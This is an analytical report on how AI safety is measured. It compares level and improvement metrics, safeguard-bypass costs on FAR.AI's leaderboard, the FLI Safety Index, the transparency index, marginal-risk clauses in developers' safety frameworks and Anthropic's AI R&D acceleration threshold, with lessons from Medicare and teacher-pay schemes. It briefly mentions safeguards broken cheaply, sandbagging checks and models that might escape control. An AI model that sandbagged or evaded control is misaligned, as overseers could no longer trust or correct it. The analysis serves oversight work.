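| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses without the filter | 60% | 2% |
| Share of harmful responses that the filter blocks | 99% | 50% |
| Harmful responses with the filter working | 0.6% | 1% |
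| Harmful responses if attackers disable the filter for 3% of requests | 2.4% | 1.0% |

X has the more effective filter, and it is the safer product as long as that filter works. If attackers can disable the filter for more than about 0.7% of requests, Y is safer. An evaluator who looked only at the reduction, or only at the result with the filter working, would choose X in both situations.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The public product's safety depends heavily on those safeguards, and comparing only Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 would not show this.

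FAR.AI, an outside research organisation, measured what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. This metric measures a model's level of security rather than its improvement. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up of defences that developers already use, which could serve as an absolute floor.

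Few companies publish enough for readers to make these comparisons themselves. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that only three of 13 companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM) disclosed tests of how well their safeguards worked. Google was not among them, nor was it among the four companies that met the index's standard for testing a main model's risks before release and publishing the results with the model. Readers therefore had less evidence to check any claim that Google's models were becoming safer.

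### Ranks and trend arrows in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades leading developers about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven expert reviewers gave nine companies letter grades in six domains, such as risk assessment and current harms. The institute converted the letters to numbers from 0 to 4.3, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. It told reviewers to apply absolute standards, so the overall grade is a level metric. The institute also prints each company's previous grade beside the new one, with an arrow if the letter has changed.

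| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 1st both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 2nd both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 3rd both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 6th to 4th |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 5th both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 8th to 6th |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 4th to 7th |
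| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 7th to 8th |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | | 9th |

Ranks exaggerated some of the changes. In winter, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Meta's old score of 1.10 would have put it fourth in summer because the scores of the companies just above it had fallen. Alibaba Cloud rose two places even though its score went down. xAI fell mostly because its own score dropped, since its old score would have placed it fifth.

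The arrows can also mislead because they track letter grades rather than scores. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and received a downward arrow because its score crossed the 2.3 boundary between C+ and C. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much but received no arrow because it stayed within the C range. One passage of the summer report still gives OpenAI a C+. Printing the change in score would avoid this problem with the arrows.

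Changes to the panel could have affected the scores. Two of the eight winter reviewers left and one joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the effect. If four reviewers graded each domain and a newcomer who marked a full grade lower replaced one of them, every company would lose 0.25 points. But strictness alone can't explain why Meta rose while the other seven companies fell. With four reviewers per domain, the newcomer would have had to favour Meta over xAI by about three full grades more than the old reviewer did to produce the whole difference between the two companies' changes.

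New criteria explain even less of the change in grades. The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D−, and xAI received an F in both editions. In four other domains, Meta's grades rose and xAI's fell.

Disclosure probably explains part of both changes. Meta ignored the institute's survey in winter but answered it in summer, while xAI did the reverse. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where Meta rose from D− to D+ and xAI fell from C to D. The answers can also supply evidence for other domains, such as details of a company's whistleblowing policy. A company can therefore improve its grade by revealing more about its existing practices, as with Refinitiv's ESG scores. But disclosure doesn't explain all of Meta's rise,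 because Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework and run more evaluations.

Critics have a stronger case against the grades themselves than against the trend across editions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. If the panel is consistently too harsh on a company, comparing two editions removes much of that bias, but Mistral had no earlier grade to compare.

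### A transparency index that changed its questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as the size of their training data or the results of their risk tests. It measures openness rather than safety, so a company could earn a point for publishing an alarming result. The average score rose sharply in the second edition and then fell almost as far in the third.

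| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Source of the information | Public documents | Companies' own reports | 7 companies' reports, 6 compiled mainly by the researchers |

Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise in 2024 to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies could earn points for information they first disclosed in those reports. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Since the index measures disclosure, this was real progress, even if the companies had changed nothing else.

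For 2025, the researchers made some points harder to earn. A company could previously get credit for describing a language model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so a lower score can mean that a company disclosed less or that the questions were harder.

The list of companies changed as well. Of the four newcomers, DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. Five companies from 2024 also dropped out, which may have raised or lowered the average.

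The averages alone therefore can't support the headline of Stanford HAI's announcement of the 2025 results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Other evidence does point to a decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% in 2025. Some companies withdrew information they had once published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its 2025 one. However, IBM and Writer raised their scores considerably despite the stricter questions.

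The order of the companies also changed. Among the six that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 66, and Amazon's rose from 12, the lowest in the index's history, to 39. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a company that fits one set of questions unusually well or badly tends to fit a new set less extremely. Effort also contributed to AI21 Labs' rise, as it gained 19 points in 2025 by responding to the researchers' first draft of its score.

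The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), promised to show whether companies were becoming more transparent and to adjust the indicators as AI changed. An index can do both if one edition uses both the old and new questions. The researchers can't easily do this afterwards. If they applied the 2025 questions to the 2024 reports, companies would lose points for not answering questions nobody had asked. Comparing only the nine unchanged indicators would be fairer, but a single disclosure would then move a company's score by 11 points out of 100.

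### Has a developer deliberately lowered its baseline?

These announcements, system cards and ratings contain no documented case of a developer deliberately lowering an early safety result to make a later one look better. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because developers run most of the tests themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. It found no sandbagging by the model when it monitored internal use, but such monitoring wouldn't reveal whether staff had deliberately chosen a weak baseline.

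OpenAI's October 2025 announcement is better explained by weak early testing. When OpenAI launched the August version of GPT-5, it had not yet created its tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania. To lower that model's scores on them, it would have had to release a worse product, at some risk to its users and its reputation. It could more easily influence the size of the improvement by choosing which conversations to include in the test, and it openly chose ones that its models had handled badly.

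In a lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, his family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. If so, some later gains could simply be restoring earlier protections, and an earlier baseline would show less progress. The family does not allege that OpenAI removed the safeguards to make later comparisons look better.

OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, so October's scores of 97.6% and 92.6% can serve as baselines. This changes OpenAI's incentives, because the next model can gain at most 2.4 points on one test and 7.4 on the other. OpenAI has said the tests may change. A harder version would leave more room for improvement, but readers could follow the trend only if OpenAI also ran the October model on it.

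## Safety frameworks that compare a model with earlier or rival models

A *safety framework* is a developer's written plan for managing severe risks. Frameworks typically define capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. A percentage in a system card mostly affects a model's reputation, but a comparison in a safety framework can affect whether the developer releases the model. The developer may decide that a model hasn't crossed a threshold because people could already get the same help elsewhere. It may also decide that weaker safeguards are enough because a rival offers similar abilities with less protection.

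Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reviewed the 13 safety frameworks organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to rivals' models.

| Developer | Version in force in October 2025 | How other models could affect decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
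| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could lower its safeguards in a similar case, but had to stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might relax security if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models |
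| Amazon | February 2025 | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attached the most conditions to lowering a safeguard. It first had to confirm rigorously that a rival's model was dangerous and poorly protected, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but that promise doesn't stop it from weakening them almost to the rival's level. If OpenAI's filter blocked 99% of harmful requests and the rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could switch to a filter that blocked 65% without breaking the promise.

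Meta's wording could mean that when several models can each help someone carry out the same attack, none of them counts as critical, because the attack doesn't depend on any one of them. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule in practice, and Meta has since published a more detailed framework.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. Anthropic adopted a broader exception in October 2024, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels.

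Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

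In its regular risk reports, Anthropic must now discuss the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and say so when it considers that risk significant, even if its own contribution is small. If it thinks industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk argument, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make it harder to use a marginal risk argument without disclosing it, but high industry-wide risk doesn't by itself stop a release.

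### Ten releases that each add 5%

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI* baseline is a fixed picture of the world without modern AI systems, for example with only 2023's technology. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it rises whenever a more dangerous model is released.

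Suppose that companies may release any model that adds no more than 5% to the risk from models already available. If ten releases in a row each add exactly 5%, all ten are allowed, and total risk rises to about 1.63 times its original level (1.05¹⁰).

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 4th | 5% | 22% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |
| 15th | 5% | 108% |

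Suppose a safety rule lets each new model be 5% riskier than the one before it, and ten models are released in a row, each by a different company. Every company could truthfully report that it had added only 5%. If the rule instead limited the total increase to 20% over a fixed baseline, such as the model that preceded the ten, the fourth release would fail, because four increases of 5% compound to about 22%.

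According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum has warned that using marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" of this kind. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster route, in which one careless company releases a much more dangerous model and its competitors quickly lower their safeguards to match. The competitors would add little or no marginal risk compared with the careless company's model. Williams and colleagues give no example of a developer that had lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses, so both routes are predictions.

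Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. Anthropic's current policy uses two. A footnote to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. Its marginal risk analysis takes account of the risks from other developers' systems. The 2023 comparison can show how much AI has added to the danger, and the comparison with current rivals how much one company could reduce it by holding back. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

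### When a rival's weak safeguards are a good excuse

Comparing a model with its rivals is easier than estimating its absolute risk, but there is also a more substantive argument for it. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, an attacker whom one developer turns away can use that model instead. The developer would then be paying for a safeguard, and perhaps falling behind its competitors, without making anyone much safer.

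However, a small difference from a baseline is reassuring only if the baseline is acceptable. Chen and colleagues state this assumption in their example of an organisation that wants AI to replace one of two people who review applications. They treat the risk from the existing pair of reviewers as tolerable, but admit that organisations rarely measure such risks and often accept a system because it has not caused a major failure. That is a reasonable starting point for a review process with a long history, but a rival's AI model released last month has no such history.

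For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three further conditions. Attackers must know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. A rival's unprotected model could help all of them, but only 40 know about it and can get it running. The filter on a second developer's model still stops the other 60. Removing that filter would raise the number of people who can get help from 40 to 100, even though the two models are equally capable.

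The defence is weaker still for accidents, because most people harmed by a chatbot weren't looking for a dangerous one. Suppose two chatbots each handle 10 million conversations about health, and one gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 while the other does so in 1 of every 10,000. Together they give dangerous advice 11,000 times, which rises to 20,000 if the safer company lowers its standard to match its rival's. Risks also add up for models that might escape human control. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second with the same independent chance raises the overall chance of a disaster to almost 2%, and Williams and colleagues warn that several could also make each other more dangerous.

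A developer also has to check that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some of their safeguards secret, and competitive pressure gives a developer a reason to underrate those safeguards.

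The defence is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight and the safeguard protects a model from theft. Outsiders can test a downloadable model directly, and a thief gains little by stealing something no better than a free download. Google DeepMind's clause on security covers roughly this case. The defence is much weaker for a company that wants to relax its protections against bad mental health advice.

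Marginal reasoning can also excuse everyone who contributes to a harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable, and AI companies that lowered their safeguards together might face similar claims.

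### The European comparison rule

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, relaxes some requirements based on how a model's safety compares with that of other models. Signatories normally have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they are exempt for a model that meets specific criteria for being "similarly safe or safer". They also don't have to give outside evaluators free access to a model if equivalently safe models are available.

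Lighter requirements make sense for a minor update to a model that has already passed a full assessment, since a second full assessment would reveal little. The risk that small increases will add up over many updates depends on which models can serve as the reference. Suppose an evaluator counts a model as "similar" if its risk is at most 2% higher than the reference model's. If each approved model becomes the reference for the next, ten updates could raise risk by about 22%. Requiring the reference to be a fully assessed model would limit the total increase since the last full assessment to 2%.

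The Code also limits drift through requirements that don't compare a model with another one. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. They must judge each risk separately as well as the total risk, and leave safety margins for flawed tests, abilities that emerge later and safeguards that attackers might get around. If the basis for an earlier decision no longer holds, they must repeat the assessment. These are level metrics, so a long series of small increases in risk would eventually exceed the limits. Each signatory proposes and justifies its own criteria, so their strictness depends partly on the developer.

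The Code doesn't settle whether a developer may use a rival's model as its baseline. Williams and colleagues think the Code allows this for security against theft when the rival's model is open, but they find it unclear on other safeguards.

### When the risk measure is itself a rate of change

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Meeting either of two tests is enough to reach the threshold. The first is a level metric, which a model meets if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second measures acceleration, and is met if Anthropic sees AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate, or expects them to, as long as automation could plausibly account for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

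Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9).

The result depends heavily on the reference period. Suppose a developer's models gained 8 points a year on a capability index during one period and 12 a year during another of equal length, both before AI contributed much to research. The models then gained 19 points last year and 20 this year.

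| Reference period | Earlier pace, in points a year | This year's pace relative to it | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower early period | 8 | 2.5 times | Yes |
| Both early periods | 10 | 2.0 times | Just |
| Faster early period | 12 | 1.7 times | No |
| Last year | 19 | 1.1 times | No |

A weak baseline makes a developer look better on an improvement metric, but here it brings stricter duties, because slow progress in the reference period makes the later acceleration look larger. A developer that wanted to avoid those duties would choose a reference period with fast progress, or a rolling one that soon includes the new pace.

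Anthropic's policy rules out a rolling baseline by comparing the current pace of progress with progress made without significant AI contributions. To meet the threshold, the current pace must be double the fastest such progress over at least three generations of models. Using the fastest pace makes the threshold harder to meet, partly because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true pace. The level test is an important backstop because a developer that had always moved quickly might never meet the acceleration test, however capable its models became.

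METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimates. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

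The interval extends well to either side of 2, so the index can't show whether the pace had doubled. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

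METR warned that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Starting the reference period earlier would probably exaggerate it further. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of AI progress, found that scores on the public version of the index began rising about twice as fast as before in early 2024. If Anthropic's models followed that pattern, their current pace would be nearly four times their pace before 2024, though the two estimates cover different sets of models.

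The threshold also requires a judgement about causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current increase to AI. In informal polls, employees said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Progress speeds up much less, because researchers must still wait for experiments to run and many ideas fail. The policy therefore measures progress rather than researchers' productivity.

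People with access to the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, interpreted the November findings differently, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

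*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company's position changed over about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said in a system card that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain.

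Anthropic could make this decision because its policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for a clear doubling would act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a test score. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it required METR to leave out the forecasts it had seen.

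## Tests of scoring rules meant to credit improvement without rewarding a weak start

Since fiscal year 2013, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, has scored about 3,000 hospitals through its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme. Each hospital gets a level score and an improvement score on each measure of care, and the higher of the two counts. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, holds back a small share of each hospital's payments and redistributes the money according to the scores. Hospitals can't rewrite this rule themselves, whereas AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them within months.

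### The better of two scores

CMS's *Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2011) sets out both formulas. Two national figures from a baseline period define the scale for each measure. The threshold is the median hospital's result, and the benchmark is the average result of the best tenth of hospitals.

achievement points = 9 × (score − threshold) / (benchmark − threshold) + 0.5

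improvement points = 10 × (score − own baseline) / (benchmark − own baseline) − 0.5

CMS rounds each result to the nearest whole number, rounding halves up. A hospital below the threshold gets no achievement points, and one that reaches the benchmark gets 10. A hospital can earn at most 9 points for improvement, and none if it hasn't beaten its own baseline. Here are two invented hospitals on a measure with a threshold of 0.6 and a benchmark of 0.9.

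| | Hospital P | Hospital Q |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Score now | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Achievement points | 0 | 1.7, which rounds to 2 |
| Improvement points | 4.5, which rounds to 5 | 0.2, which rounds to 0 |
| Points that count | 5 | 2 |

P still performs worse than both Q and the median hospital, but it earns more than twice as many points as Q. CMS can't prevent this by setting a minimum performance standard, because the law that created the programme forbids one.

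The rule does limit who can benefit from improvement points, because they can exceed achievement points only for a hospital that began below the threshold. Let x be the share of the distance from threshold to benchmark that a hospital has covered. The achievement formula gives 9x + 0.5. If the hospital started exactly at the threshold, the improvement formula gives 10x − 0.5, which is lower by 1 − x. A higher start reduces the improvement score further.

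One commenter warned CMS that hospitals already above the national benchmarks had a reason to do badly for a while and then earn improvement points. CMS replied that this was "difficult to envision", because achievement can earn 10 points and improvement only 9. That is right for hospitals near the benchmark but not for middling ones. A hospital that stays at 0.64 earns 2 points. If it scored 0.20 in the baseline period and then returned to 0.64, it would earn 6. If the baseline period also counts towards an earlier year's payment, the hospital loses its 2 points for that year but still earns 6 over the two years instead of 4. A hospital at 0.80 that did the same would earn 8 points over the two years instead of 14.

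The arithmetic shows that a loophole exists, but it doesn't show that any hospital has used it. To do so, a hospital would have to treat its patients much worse during the baseline period or record their care inaccurately. When CMS published the final rule, it was too late to try this for the first round, because the baseline period had ended more than a year earlier, in March 2010. CMS also rejected a proposal for a separate, lower benchmark for improvement, partly because it might encourage better hospitals to underperform.

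### Who gained, and whether care improved

*Payment Tied to Patient Experience Improvement Benefits Hospitals Serving Minority Patients* (Syrop, 2016) describes a study of 3,152 hospitals in 2015, led by Marc Elliott of the RAND Corporation. Achievement, which scores a hospital's level of performance, accounted for 96% of the differences between hospitals' patient-experience scores. Improvement points still helped low-performing hospitals, which disproportionately served minority patients.

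A separate bonus for consistency, worth up to 20 points, depends on the weakest of a hospital's eight survey results, so polite doctors can't make up for dirty wards. A hospital gets the full bonus only if all eight results reach the national median, and gets nothing if any of them is as bad as the worst hospital's baseline result. An AI evaluator could score a model's worst category of harm in the same way, although the lowest of several noisy results tends to look worse than the true level.

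Improvement points did not remove the disadvantage of weak starters. GAO's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, found that hospitals with many low-income patients generally had lower quality scores and were more likely than others to receive a penalty. Most bonuses and penalties in 2017 were modest, at less than $100,000.

GAO traced bonuses for some hospitals with poor quality scores to the way CMS combined the scores, not to improvement points. Low spending per patient could outweigh poor care, and CMS gave extra weight to the remaining scores when one was missing. Suppose a hospital scores 90 for efficiency and 30 in each of three quality areas. With equal weights its total is 45, but if one quality score is missing, the total rises to 50. CMS later required scores in at least three areas instead of two. A developer that skips a safety test on which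 it would score poorly would gain in the same way if the evaluator averaged the remaining scores.

Patients' ratings of hospitals rose after Medicare's incentive programme began, but probably not because of it. Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues (2017), in *Patient hospital experience improved modestly*, found no evidence that the incentives had produced meaningful gains. The Commonwealth Fund, which supported the research, reports that overall ratings at 3,452 hospitals rose by 6.1 percentage points between 2008 and 2014, and rose most at hospitals that started low. Regression to the mean would produce part of that pattern even without incentives.

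A comparison with small rural hospitals outside the programme gave a similar result. Over the first four years, neither clinical procedures nor patients' experience improved significantly more at hospitals in the programme than at those outside it. The death rate among pneumonia patients fell by 0.4 percentage points more at hospitals in the programme, but changes in death rates for heart attack and heart failure patients did not differ significantly.

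However, hospitals do seem to respond to the scoring incentives. Norton, Lawton and Li (2020), in *Moneyball in Medicare*, calculated how much each of about 2,700 hospitals would gain by moving up a tenth of the national ranking on four measures, three of them survival rates. Hospitals improved more on the measures where they had more to gain. Some had no incentive on a given measure, and even a small incentive had more effect than none. The finding is compatible with the disappointing overall results, since an incentive can shift effort from one measure to another without raising average quality.

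Part of the response may also be regression to the mean, because a hospital's past score helps determine what it can gain. A related Medicare programme penalises hospitals when too many patients are readmitted. According to *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, regression to the mean could explain between 35% and 48% of the improvement at hospitals with an incentive, depending on the condition. For hip and knee surgery, it could explain 3.6 points of a 10.4-point fall in the measure of excess readmissions.

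Chance also affects the rankings. *So Many Hospitals, So Little Information* (Friedson, Horrace and Marier, 2019) concluded that the programme's scores held too little information to tell many hospitals apart reliably. In 2013, for example, the threshold for giving surgical patients antibiotics on time was 97.35% and the benchmark was 99.98%, so nine points covered a range of only 2.63 percentage points. At a hospital with 200 such patients, one late dose changed the result by half a percentage point and the score by nearly two points. Safety tests on which most AI models fail only 1% or 2% of the time would have the same problem.

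Besstremyannaya and Golovan (2019), in *Physicians' altruism in incentives contracts*, found evidence that quality fell at the top-performing hospitals even after allowing for regression to the mean, especially on the measures most closely linked to patients' benefit. They suggest that payment displaced doctors' concern for their patients. A simpler possible explanation is that hospitals at the benchmark already had all 10 points and could earn nothing more by improving.

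Medicare's advisers prefer a plain level metric. MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2019) urged Congress to replace the existing hospital quality programmes with one that scores every hospital against the same absolute targets, set in advance, and accounts for differences in patients' social risk. MedPAC also favours measures that cover all medical conditions together, because more observations reduce random variation. The programme was still running when CMS set its rules for fiscal year 2027, according to the National Law Review.

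### Comparing only those who started level

Medicare compares a hospital that started at 0.20 with one that started at 0.62. In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2012) proposed a rule that avoids such comparisons by ranking each pupil only against pupils in other classes who had the same starting score. A teacher's bonus would depend on the average rank of the class.

Suppose five pupils in different schools all begin at 40 and finish at 44, 47, 50, 53 and 58. The teacher of the pupil who reached 53 beat three of the four rivals. Pupils who began at 80 are in a separate contest, so a teacher with a weak class is compared only on pupils with similar starting scores and gains nothing from having an easy intake. Because everyone in a contest started with the same score, regression to the mean should shift their results by about the same amount, provided they come from similar groups. The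 scheme needs only ranks, so the authority can write a new test each year without putting it on the same scale as the old one, which makes it harder to teach to the test.

Barlevy and Neal showed that, under their assumptions, well-chosen prizes in these contests lead teachers to make the socially best effort. But someone who can lower a starting score can still enter an easier contest. In schools, the starting score is often set by a different teacher, who was paid for a high one, whereas an AI developer produces both its baseline and its later result.

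Two field trials compared this scheme with simpler ones. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka and colleagues (2019) assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to different kinds of bonus. Some bonuses depended on the class's average score at the end of the year, some on its average gain (the closest match to a simple improvement metric) and some on percentiles. Teachers paid by percentile did better than those on the two simpler schemes, and pupils throughout the class benefited.

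In Tanzania, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, compared pay for percentile with bonuses for each pupil who passed any of several fixed skill levels. Both schemes raised test scores. The fixed levels worked at least as well, were easier to run and gave teachers clearer targets. This doesn't contradict the Chinese result, because the Chinese level scheme paid for a class average, whereas the Tanzanian one included a level that weak pupils could reach. Neither trial ran long enough to show whether teachers would learn to depress starting scores.

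The Tanzanian scheme is also easier to adapt for AI. Pay for percentile needs many competitors with the same starting score, and there may be no other developer that started at 40%. Even if there were, the developer that went from 40% to 10% could win its contest while the one that went from 4% to 2% lost to a rival that reached 1%. Suppose instead that a buyer pays $50,000 a year for each of five fixed failure rates that a model meets: 20%, 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%.

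| | Developer A (40% to 10%) | Developer B (4% to 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels met at the baseline | 0 | 3 |
| Levels met now | 2 | 4 |
| Annual payment at the baseline | $0 | $150,000 |
| Annual payment now | $100,000 | $200,000 |

A's payment rises by more than B's, but B still earns more in total, and neither would have gained by starting worse. However, the buyer has to pay B every year for safety it already had. The payment steps also give a developer at 9% little reason to reach 6%, so a buyer would need to place the steps close together.

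### Taking chance out of the baseline

Fixed levels remove the reward for a weak start, but luck still affects scores. Evaluators can reduce its effect with three statistical methods, all of which are easier to apply to AI than to schools or hospitals.

The simplest method is to average several tests. If one test has a reliability of r, the average of k equally good tests has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so three tests with a reliability of 0.5 give an average with a reliability of 0.75. Kane and Staiger more than doubled the explanatory power of their forecasts with a weighted average that gives past years more weight when a single year's score is unreliable and when a school's lasting quality changes slowly.

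That second condition often fails for AI developers, who can replace a whole model at once. Averaging developer A's 40% and 10% gives 25%, which matches neither model's result. Evaluators should instead average repeated tests of the same model, using fresh prompts each time.

A *shrunken* score is a result moved towards the average of all models, with noisier results moved further. *Improving School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2001) applied this method to schools because less than half of the variance in their reading gains came from lasting differences. The adjusted scores predicted later results much better than a single year's average did.

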